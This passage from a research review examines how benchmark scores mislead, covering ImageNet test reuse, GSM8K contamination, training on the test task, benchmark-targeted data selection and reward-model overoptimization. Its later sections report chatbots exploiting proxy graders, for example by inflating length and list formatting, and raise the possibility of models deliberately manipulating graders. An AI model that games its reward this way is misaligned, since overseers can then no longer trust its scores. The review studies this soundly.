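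Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at the 34 competitions that Kaggle scored by plain accuracy, the largest of which had over 35,000 submissions. In most of them, the average gap between public and private scores was under two points, and either score was about as likely to be the higher one. Five competitions had larger gaps. One had a split that was not really random, and the other four had very little test data, in one case only 90 public items. Among the top tenth of submissions, the gaps were somewhat wider, though usually still below one point. Roelofs and colleagues found more gaps than chance alone would produce, so they don't claim that there was no overfitting. They suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

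So even the level of the scores held up under heavy reuse when the new items came from the same source. This makes the choice of images a more likely cause of the fall in ImageNet scores than adaptive overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues did not study the ranking of contestants, because close rivals can change places by chance. Their overall finding also has exceptions. *MLE-bench* (2024), a benchmark that enters AI agents in past Kaggle competitions, reports that some submissions had overfitted to the public leaderboards, and it uses only the private ones.

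Recht and colleagues' new photographs showed the same 1,000 classes as the old ones and came from the same website, which might be why the order survived. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset to avoid those similarities. It also has 1,000 classes, with 1,000 images each, but none of the classes are in ImageNet. They chose the images from a huge web crawl by comparing captions with dictionary definitions, and nobody checked the labels. A model they trained to tell the two datasets apart was right 97% of the time.

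They then trained nine well-known designs, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022), from scratch on ImageNot. For the ImageNet ranking, they used published, pretrained versions of the same designs. Because they knew which ranking to expect, they fixed the amount of tuning in advance and made it equal for all nine, so that they could not keep adjusting a design until it ranked as expected. The designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, although accuracies ran from about 40% to 60% instead of 57% to 85%. The relative improvements over AlexNet on the two datasets lay almost on a straight line, with a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99.

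This is strong evidence about designs, but it covers only nine. Salaudeen and Hardt also picked them partly for their popularity, so the sample leaves out methods that did well on ImageNet but nobody used again. When they repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10, many of the best designs were too close to rank with confidence. They also acknowledge that in earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues, the order did not carry over cleanly to some smaller and older image datasets.

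### Why reuse did so little harm

Blum and Hardt had suggested one reason before anyone collected the new photographs. Researchers who use a test only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder. They ignore the small score differences that the attack with random lists depends on.

Another reason is that the models resembled each other. Mania and colleagues compared the 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. When the test images happen to suit one model, they also suit others that make the same mistakes, so each additional model adds less chance of a lucky score. Mania and colleagues calculate that, for models fixed in advance, this similarity allows about four times as many to be evaluated on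 the same test.

The number of classes matters too. When there are only two possible answers, a contestant who learns that one is wrong knows the right one, but on ImageNet 999 possible answers remain. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that in the worst case the number of submissions needed to inflate a score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. They also tried to inflate a score on ImageNet, using an existing model to narrow down the likely answers. Their best attempt gained about 3 points with 5,000 submissions, and they doubt that a well-meaning researcher would do anything so elaborate by accident. This explanation does not apply to Kaggle's two-class problems.

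Researchers may also have dropped methods that worked only on ImageNet. They routinely reused ImageNet designs on other image tasks, where a trick that suited only the 50,000 test photographs would have been useless. This seems plausible for both imitative and landmark designs, but none of these studies tested it, and a design's recent popularity is weak evidence of what researchers abandoned.

### What changed

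The ranking of the best ImageNet models did eventually become doubtful, because of the labels. Many photographs show several things, and Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet's images have more than one plausible label. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared models' old scores with their accuracy on a new set of human labels. The two rose together among the lower-scoring half of the models but were less closely related among the better ones, several of which agreed with the new labels more often than ImageNet's original labels did. Beyond that point, a model could raise its score by learning which of several reasonable labels ImageNet's makers had preferred. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law, as with the faulty answer key in the arithmetic test.

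The conditions behind the older result no longer hold for language models. ImageNet researchers trained their models on a known set of images for a single task, and by convention they used the test photographs only for scoring. Information about the answers could therefore leak only through the scores. A score on 50,000 items can take 50,001 values, so it carries less than 16 bits of information, while the full list of answers contains nearly 500,000 bits. A language model whose training data includes the test answers can learn them all without a single submission. The order of language models in a ranking is also less certain because some are better prepared for the test than others and because the ranking combines many tasks.

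The explanations for why ImageNet lasted so long cover only leaks through scores, not leaked answers. New test items can still expose leaked answers, but their writers have to show that the new items are as hard as the old ones. On ImageNet, a change in how often workers had picked the images moved accuracy by 14 points.

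## GSM8K: leaked questions and practice for the test

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. In one of them, a man sends a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the task is to work out how many pages he writes in a year (624). The problems need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, usually in several steps, and software checks the final number. The problems and their worked solutions are public, so models may have trained on them. By June 2024 the top models' reported scores were above 95%, and nobody outside the companies knew how much of that was due to memorization.

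### A fresh copy of the test

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built a new test, GSM1k, to match GSM8K, as Recht and colleagues had done for ImageNet. They worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Human writers looked at three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps, then wrote new ones with the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Other workers solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed this check and a final audit. The team then cut the set to 1,205 to match the size of the answers in GSM8K, since models have more trouble with large numbers.

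Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the new problems were as hard as the old ones. Nineteen people tried to pick out one GSM1k problem from among four GSM8K problems and succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people, given 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could, averaged 4.1 from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k, so the new test may be slightly easier. Two old language models that could not have seen GSM8K also did about equally well on both, but models of that age solve so few of these problems that this is weak evidence.

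The largest drop from GSM8K to GSM1k was 8 percentage points in the final version of the paper (earlier versions give a different maximum). Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models scored higher on GSM8K than on GSM1k in almost every version and size. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly, while OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude showed little or none of it. These family patterns are better evidence than any single gap, because chance alone can produce a three-point difference between two tests of this size for a model that gets about 80% right.

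Even the models whose scores dropped most could still do arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K but still solved over half of the new problems, about as many as Llama-2-70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters. A gap of this size barely affects a comparison between a strong model and a weak one, but it can easily reverse the order of two models with similar scores. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard for open models did substantially worse on GSM1k, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to Goodhart's law.

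They suggest that the leading models have small gaps either because the companies filtered their data more carefully or because the models are good enough to solve the new problems whether or not they saw the old ones. They favour the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. High scores also limit the size of the gap, because leaked answers help only with questions that a model would otherwise get wrong. A model that could solve 95% of GSM8K unaided can gain at most five points from them, so a small gap near the top of the scale is weak evidence that a model never saw the test.

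If leaks caused the gaps, the models with the largest gaps should also be the most likely to reproduce GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues measured the per-character probability each model gave to the exact text of the test problems, and found a rank correlation of 0.36 with the size of the gap. (The abstract calls this figure a squared correlation, which would make the link stronger, but the paper's other statistics fit a rank correlation better.) Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, however, had a very large gap but gave the problems a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it against an automated grader of solution steps, which may have passed on GSM8K's reasoning without its questions. The Llemma models gave the problems a high probability and had a few of them in their training data, yet showed almost no gap. Copied questions therefore explain only part of the inflation. Developers may also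 have collected problems that resemble GSM8K's, or released whichever version of a model scored best on it.

### The same question in other words

Developers usually look for leaked test items by matching text. For GPT-3, OpenAI searched the training data for runs of 13 words that also occurred in a test. This kind of search misses reworded questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training example a semantic duplicate if it sets the same task as a test item, or a more general one, so that learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item. They call training on semantic duplicates soft contamination.

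Most companies keep their training data secret, so the team searched the data used to train Olmo 3, an open model whose makers publish it. They took a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all the data from later training stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. A model turned every passage and test item into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. For two programming benchmarks, the team took the passages closest to each item, usually a hundred from each of five datasets, and had a language model judge which were duplicates.

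Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. They also found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since dealt with the ZebraLogic copies. Standard filters would have missed most of the reworded items. When the researchers ran published filtering methods on the duplicates they had confirmed, no single method removed more than 6.5%.

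They describe their counts as lower bounds, since they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates. But the judge also wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates in a hand-checked sample. At that rate, it would almost certainly accept at least one of a hundred unrelated passages, so a stronger model rechecked everything it had accepted. The CodeForces figure depends a good deal on that recheck. A safer figure is 28.4%, the share of CodeForces problems whose single closest match was a duplicate. The MBPP result is hardly in doubt, because about 40% of the closest passages were duplicates.

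Developers can search for leaked questions more thoroughly in smaller datasets. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a comparison of 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, including GSM8K's, that checked for similar meaning as well as similar wording. This is hard to do for the trillions of words in a pretraining corpus.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much duplicates raise scores. They split each benchmark in half and trained Olmo 3 on exact or reworded copies of one half, with worked solutions by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the trained model on both halves and on a control, a different benchmark meant to cover similar abilities. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

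| Training data | Before | Copied half | Other half | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3, 27.7 |
| MuSR, loosest rewording | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3, 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1, 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3, 49.2 |
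| MBPP, reworded | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

MuSR consists of reasoning puzzles in story form, such as murder mysteries. Training on 125 of them raised accuracy by about 21 points, both on those puzzles and on the 125 left out of training. Training on passages that were similar to the MuSR items but not duplicates made almost no difference. On ZebraLogic, training on paraphrases barely helped, and training on more heavily reworded versions lowered the scores.

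Spiesberger and colleagues use "shallow generalisation" to mean a gain that extends to the rest of a benchmark but not to related ones. Their evidence that gains don't reach related benchmarks is thin. Olmo 3 was close to guessing on the control for MuSR, so a real improvement might not have shown up, and the control for ZebraLogic consists of science questions rather than logic puzzles. The most suitable control was HumanEval, another programming test, and training on the reworded MBPP exercises raised the score on it by almost 12 points.

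The team also tested a more realistic rate of duplication. From the MBPP search, they estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given item, so they mixed reworded MuSR puzzles into ordinary training data at that rate. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the unpractised half was higher than in a clean run by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5 (the Qwen models come from the Chinese company Alibaba). Olmo 3's difference was partly due to the clean run getting worse. The test was also still somewhat artificial. MuSR had no duplicates in the Olmo data that the team searched, so they used the rate for MBPP's programming exercises, which are much more common. They also duplicated all 125 puzzles in one half at once, so 5% of the training data resembled a single benchmark.

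These results show a limit to what GSM1k could detect. Its writers imitated GSM8K closely, so its problems are like the unpractised half of MuSR. If a developer trains a model on reworded GSM8K problems and it gets better at all problems of that type, its scores on both tests rise together and no gap appears. A new test of the same kind therefore reveals memorised problems but not practice on that type of problem. Spiesberger and colleagues claim that benchmark gains are "confounded (and so partially shallow), not that they are illusory".

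### Training on the test task

*From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026), a paper about choosing data for fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), distinguishes leaked test questions from training on related tasks, which a model can do without ever seeing the test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) study the effects of training on related tasks in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, and do not regard it as cheating. From late 2023, developers openly described adding question-and-answer data to pretraining, or choosing their mix of text by its effect on benchmark scores. Researchers have since automated that choice, as in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025).

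Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took 56 base models, which have had pretraining but no later training as chatbots, and divided them into those from before and after November 2023. Newer models often use more computing power, so a plain comparison of scores would be unfair. The team fitted the equation

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

C is the computing power used for pretraining, c is the point (on the log scale) below which models do no better than guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power. This lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

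They then gave every model the same practice before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and some that had been scoring no better than guessing gained ten points or more. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on both tests, too little to distinguish from zero.

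Two other experiments suggest that this result isn't only due to heavy training flattening any difference between models. In one, the team trained only the older models on the practice data and compared them with copies that hadn't had this training. The trained models led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, close to the lead of the newer models. In the other, the team changed the format of the questions. MMLU questions list four options for the model to choose from. ARC and HellaSwag, tests of school science and common sense, also have four options, but testers usually hide them from the model and check which one it rates as the most likely continuation of the question. In that form, newer models had no clear advantage over older ones. When the team listed the options, as in MMLU, the newer models led by 12 and 11 points. Their lead on MMLU also disappeared when the team removed the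 list.

Memorised questions can't explain this, since the questions were the same in both formats. The newer models were better at picking an answer from a list, but it isn't clear that they knew more. This resembles the chemistry example of causal Goodhart.

Some of the newer models' lead remained after all models had the same practice for the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the best accuracy reached at each level of computing power, before and after November 2023, and measured the area between the two curves. Equal practice shrank that area to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K, and they describe the remaining lead as modest. This comparison measures progress per unit of computing power, but the best models also improved because developers spent more on computing power. Newer models could also match older ones at a much smaller size. Llama 3 8B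 nearly matched Llama 2 70B after a similar amount of computation in pretraining, and it costs far less to run.

The models' ranking was less robust. Before the extra practice, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models beat Meta's Llama 2 at equal computing power, while the Pythia research models scored at chance level. Afterwards, all three families followed much the same curve of score against computing power. The Pythia models' earlier scores reflected a lack of practice rather than an inability to do the task.

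### Whether equal practice makes rankings agree

Hardt doubts that rankings of language models still carry over from one test to another. In a follow-up study, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Guanhua Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested whether the rankings agree again when all models get equal practice. They trained 61 models separately on the training data of each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 trained models, and ranked the models on each test before and after this training.

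Kendall's τ measures agreement between two benchmarks as the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ over all pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 before the training to 0.76 after it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on 76% of model pairs before the training and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84, so models' rankings on similar tests had disagreed largely because of unequal practice.

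After fine-tuning, a single factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%. In terms of the earlier illustration with many tests, equal practice removed much of the independent error, though the remaining factor may include shared error as well as capability. The factor rises with the computing power used in pretraining. For base models, the ranking after fine-tuning also agrees well (τ = 0.78) with how well they predicted new text from 2025 before fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning is unlikely to have created the agreement.

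The agreement may be weaker for the comparisons readers care about most, because the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and nearly any test can separate the largest of these from the smallest. The team also left out six benchmarks where the training went wrong, for example because many models did not improve. Many newer benchmarks come without training data, and some companies don't readily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models.

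Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, get around the lack of training data by letting a model practise on the test questions, with almost no answers provided. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. The model first learns the expected format from one question whose answer is known. On each of the other questions, the reward goes to the answer it gives most often. This also brought the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA closer together. On MATH500, a harder mathematics test, changing the starting question changed the result by less than one point, whereas changing the training data for ordinary fine-tuning changed it by over 16 points.

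Developers who fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B for reasoning reported that their variants beat it by 27 points on average. After Wang and Heckel gave the base model and its variants the same practice, the difference almost vanished. However, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, kept a consistent lead.

Wang and Heckel suggest that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. However, the 27 points are based on scores from other people's papers, so differences in test settings may account for some of them. More importantly, many of the variants owed their advantage to reinforcement learning on mathematics, and the repair gives the base model the same kind of training. If the base model then catches up, it doesn't follow that the variants' training was useless. A different objection, that the models simply adapted to the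 particular test questions, is weaker, because models that practised on half of MATH500 did almost equally well on the other half.

### Practice as distortion or as capability

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare their fix to altitude training. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. The organisers did not ban such training afterwards, and it became normal for everyone.

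A model that has practised word problems really does solve more of them, just as those runners really were faster in Mexico City. Anyone who wants a model for school arithmetic, used as the company supplies it, is better off with the practised one. The newer models' 19-point lead on GSM8K is real in that sense, but it misleads people who take it as a sign of better general reasoning. How badly it misleads them depends on what the practice taught. On MMLU, models learned to choose from a list of options, which hardly anyone needs outside an exam. On GSM8K, the model has to work out and write down the answer itself, so the practised skill is much closer to the one the test is meant to measure. The MBPP duplicates are similar. One contained a function that flattens a nested list, which is an MBPP problem but also something every programmer learns to do.

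Spiesberger and colleagues raise a more general form of this objection to their own argument. Developers may now try to include every common task in training instead of aiming for models that can handle unfamiliar ones. If they succeed, a model could be very useful even with largely shallow abilities. The team accepts this but doubts that such a model would be equivalent in practice to one that can handle unfamiliar tasks.

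Buyers and researchers may therefore need different scores. Guanhua Zhang and colleagues recommend the ordinary score to people who will use a model as it is, and the score after all models have had equal practice to those who plan to adapt it. When outsiders can't fine-tune a model, Spiesberger and colleagues suggest also reporting its score on a second benchmark from the same field, where it already scores well above chance. If a new version improves on the famous test but not on the second one, the gain probably came from practice.

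## Experiments that optimise for imperfect measures on purpose

The GSM8K studies compared finished models, and outsiders could only guess how hard each developer had optimised for the score. In an experiment, researchers can pick an imperfect measure, optimise for it by a known amount, and check the result against something they did not optimise for. Most such experiments use automated graders as the measure, but one from 2025 used ordinary benchmarks and pretraining.

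### Choosing web text to match a test

Benchmark scores already influence how developers filter web text for training. In July 2025, researchers at Apple made the influence direct in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*. They call their method benchmark-targeted ranking, or BETR, and it has three steps:

1. An existing model turns benchmark examples and a sample of 10 million web documents into embeddings. The examples come from the benchmarks' training sets, so the test items play no part.
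2. For each example, the team ranks the documents by similarity. A document's score is the best rank it gets for any example, which favours a document very close to one question over a document fairly close to many.
3. A simple classifier learns to tell the top 10% of the sample from the rest. The team runs it over the whole corpus, which is too large for direct comparison, and keeps the best-scoring tenth of the text.

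The team trained over 500 models this way and with rival filters, using data from two large web corpora, DCLM-RefinedWeb and Nemotron-CC. Most training runs used between 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOPs (arithmetic operations).

A filter like this might select leaked test questions. To prevent that, the team searched RefinedWeb for runs of 8 to 13 words that also occurred in the test items and removed the matches. This lowered the average score by only 0.2 points, about as much as chance variation between training runs. The team did not clean Nemotron-CC, because a model had reworded much of it and word matching would have missed those parts. Spiesberger and colleagues' results suggest that reworded questions may have remained in RefinedWeb too. Still, even the documents BETR ranked highest were only moderately similar to the benchmark examples, so copied questions probably explain little of the gain.

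### One target, ten or thirty-nine

The team tested its models on ten popular benchmarks, which it calls Core, including MMLU, HellaSwag and TriviaQA (a general-knowledge quiz). It selected training text to match one of the ten, all ten, or a separate set of 39 benchmarks called Noncore. The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of the shorter training runs on RefinedWeb.

| Text selected to match | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA | Average of the ten |
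|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unfiltered) | 56.1 | 27.4 | 33.7 | 56.0 |
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 54.1 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 58.7 |
| All ten Core benchmarks | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 62.3 |
| The 39 Noncore benchmarks | 55.0 | 53.3 | 38.3 | 60.9 |

Selecting text for HellaSwag raised the HellaSwag score by 5 points and cut the TriviaQA score by more than half. In five of the ten single-benchmark runs, the average over all ten tests was lower than with unfiltered text. Someone who saw only the targeted score would have thought these five models were better.

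Targeting all ten benchmarks avoided most of these losses within Core. To measure the effect outside Core, the team trained models of the same size, 7 billion parameters, on ten times as much text (1.4 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words) and tested them on Noncore as well. The table below includes DCLM-Baseline, an earlier filter whose developers tried different examples of good text and compared the benchmark results.

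| Training text | RefinedWeb: Core | RefinedWeb: Noncore | Nemotron-CC: Core | Nemotron-CC: Noncore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.9 | 45.0 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 | 65.9 | 50.4 |
| BETR, matched to Core | 66.5 | 44.2 | 67.5 | 48.5 |
| BETR, matched to Noncore | 65.0 | 46.4 | 66.6 | 50.6 |

On RefinedWeb, the model trained for Core came first on Core but tied for last on Noncore. It gained 3.2 points on the ten targeted benchmarks and nothing on the 39 others. The paper calls this an example of Goodhart's law, which fits the ranking, but broad ability mostly stayed flat rather than declining. The clearest loss was in symbolic problem solving, where accuracy fell from 22.5% to 20.8%. On Nemotron-CC, the model trained for Core gained 3.5 points on Noncore, although two of its rivals gained more. One of them, DCLM-Baseline, may have had an advantage because the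 Noncore benchmarks come from the same research group's test suite.

The team also expresses the gains as compute multipliers. A multiplier of 2 means a model reaches the same score with half the computing power. Text matched to Core had a multiplier of 4.7 over unfiltered text on both corpora. Its multiplier over DCLM-Baseline was 1.8 on RefinedWeb and 2.5 on Nemotron-CC, and its multiplier over Nemotron-CC's own quality filter was 2.8. A developer could therefore raise its Core scores as much by switching from unfiltered text to text matched to Core as by using nearly five times as much computing power, and the Core scores alone would not show which it had done.

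The results for the 39 other benchmarks, Noncore, are more encouraging. Text matched to Noncore raised the Core average by 1.7 points on both corpora, between half and two thirds of the gain from targeting Core directly. Its compute multiplier on Core was about 3 over unfiltered text. Variety seems to have mattered. When the team added Noncore benchmarks to the target a few at a time, the Core average stayed flat for the first five and then rose steadily. This fits the idea that a narrow trick helps less when the target includes many different tests.

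But the gain on untargeted benchmarks was uneven. On PIQA, a Core test of physical common sense, models trained on text matched to Noncore did worse than models trained on unfiltered text, and needed at least twice the computing power to reach the same score. Core and Noncore also consist largely of the same kind of academic test, so part of the shared gain may come from familiarity with such tests.

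This experiment is the closest of those here to competition between laboratories, and the team argues that BETR only speeds up what developers already do. The team did not check whether the differences last through the later training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot, and laboratories use far more computing power. Larger models did best with looser filtering, and on Nemotron-CC the team estimates that the best share of text to keep grows from 3% at 10²⁰ FLOPs to 30% at 10²³. If that holds, big models may lose less breadth to this kind of targeting, but the team did not test that directly, and they could also lose more.

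### Pushing a grader past its peak

BETR selects training text once, and the model then learns from it. In a line of experiments that began in 2022, researchers instead keep optimising for a score until it stops being useful. The first, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI, studies reward models. Developers train these automated graders on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use them to train chatbots.

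To find out when a grader's scores become misleading, researchers would need to ask people to judge a huge number of answers. The OpenAI team instead used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of people. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy graders on the results. They then optimised a language model for a proxy's score and measured the gold score of the resulting answers.

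They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers to each question and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores serve as the rewards. For both, the team measured how far the answers had moved from those of the original model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For best-of-n it is

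KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

with natural logarithms. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and setting the gold score of the original model to zero, they found that these curves fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

In both curves, a reflects how much the gold score gains at first, and b reflects how much the proxy's errors reduce it later. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b). The other curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1).

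Take best-of-n with the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| Answers per question (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers. The gold score peaks at about 150 answers, and by 60,000 it has lost a third of its gain. The proxy score rises throughout, so anyone watching only that score would see steady progress. The real coefficients differed between proxies, but the shape of the curve was the same. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

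One of the questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From a hundred, it picked an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, which it rated much higher than the sponge but which had a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a pothole, which had a higher gold score than the sponge. The smooth curve appears only in the average over many questions.

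If the proxy's errors had been normally distributed and independent of quality, the gold score would have risen more slowly but would not have fallen. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because heavily optimised answers no longer resemble the ones the proxy was trained on. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the decline was weaker. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance, so it did not exploit the grader sooner despite being more capable. However, the team compared only two model sizes, and they warn that the curves may no longer hold once models can manipulate a grader deliberately.

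They also calculate what should happen if developers replace the grader partway through. If developers train a new proxy on fresh choices k times at equal intervals, and a and b stay the same each time, the final gold score under reinforcement learning rises by bd log k. This formula is a calculation, not an experimental result, and it can't hold for very large k. The benchmark counterpart would be to replace a test before developers have exploited it too far.

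Later work has extended the finding but has not settled how to predict the peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a chatbot on people's choices without a separate grader. It used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026) still treats the OpenAI experiment as its closest forerunner. It argues that earlier research often took the proxy as given instead of examining how far a model can safely move for the amount of preference data behind the proxy.

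The OpenAI experiment resembles benchmark competition only loosely. No public benchmark lets a developer try 60,000 answers to each question, and a fixed answer to an arithmetic problem leaves less room for error than a grader's learned preferences. The coefficients can't be applied to benchmarks either, because nobody has a value of d for a laboratory. Even within the experiment, reinforcement learning covered much more distance than best-of-n for the same improvement, so d can't be used to compare optimisation pressure across methods. The experiment does show that a score can keep rising after real quality has begun to fall, and that the score alone may not reveal when this happens. This matters most for benchmarks where an AI model or a crowd of users judges the answers.

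### Averaging several graders

A developer who distrusts one grader can train several and combine their scores, in the hope that their errors differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tried this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a set-up much like OpenAI's. They trained five proxies on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. In many of the experiments they also reversed 25% of the gold model's choices, because people often disagree about which answer is better.

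They combined the five graders' scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose a good answer gets 0.8 from all five graders, while a bad one gets 0 from four and 5 from the last. The bad answer has the higher mean, 1.0, so one faulty grader is enough to get it chosen. The good answer wins if the lowest score is used, since the bad answer's lowest is 0, or if the penalty for disagreement is large enough.

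With best-of-n and up to 12,500 answers per question, the gold score did not decline under the two cautious rules. It did not decline under the plain mean either when the labels were clean, but with 25% of them reversed it rose and then fell. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules only delayed the decline unless the team also added a small penalty for moving away from the original model. With a single grader, that penalty had to be 20 times larger, which reduced quality considerably. Going from three graders to four helped noticeably, but a fifth added little. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found a similar decline with one grader and a similar benefit from a design that needs less computation, in which three scoring layers share one underlying model.

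None of these rules helps if all five graders give the bad answer a 5. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for such shared errors in graders trained on people's real choices. At Google, they pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes. For each task, they fine-tuned each model five times, giving 25 graders per size. On familiar data, graders of the same size were almost equally accurate. But when two graders with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

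Averaging graders' scores helped more when the graders were more diverse. In a test on summarising Reddit posts, the team used the largest graders for best-of-n selection and a still larger grader to judge the results. The judge rated the selected summary above one from the original model in 85.3% of cases when a single grader made the selection, 87.3% when the selection used the mean score of five graders with the same pretraining, and 90% when the five had different pretraining. Under reinforcement learning, too, the judge's scores fell most often with single graders and least often with the more diverse groups.

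But Eisenstein and colleagues identified five bad habits that averaging did not prevent. When they trained a chatbot for helpfulness, the share of answers in list form rose from about 8% in the human data to roughly 50%. Training for good summaries doubled their length and the amount of text they copied from the original post. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error. In each case all the graders gave the answers high scores, so a cautious rule that penalised disagreement had no effect. The team attributes this to training having moved the answers far from anything in the human data, where all the graders extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

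The earlier illustration with many tests also had a shared error, but here the optimisation selected for the error and enlarged it. People only slightly preferred longer summaries, and training amplified that preference until the summaries were twice as long. Benchmarks should have more varied errors than five graders trained on the same choices, since different people write them for different purposes. But when many benchmarks use the same question format or the same AI model as judge, they are more like those graders.

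The choice of judge also affected how much damage the Google team could detect. For most comparisons, the team used a large grader trained on the same human choices as the graders under test. When the team repeated some of these comparisons with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those choices, it found more cases in which further optimisation had made the answers worse.

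## Chatbot Arena: choosing which results to publish

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks chatbots by visitors' votes. Researchers from several universities, working together as LMSYS, opened it in May 2023, and it later became a company, LMArena, now called Arena. Because people judge the answers, the ranking does not depend on an automated grader. But votes are an imperfect measure of capability too, and developers compete hard for a high rank.

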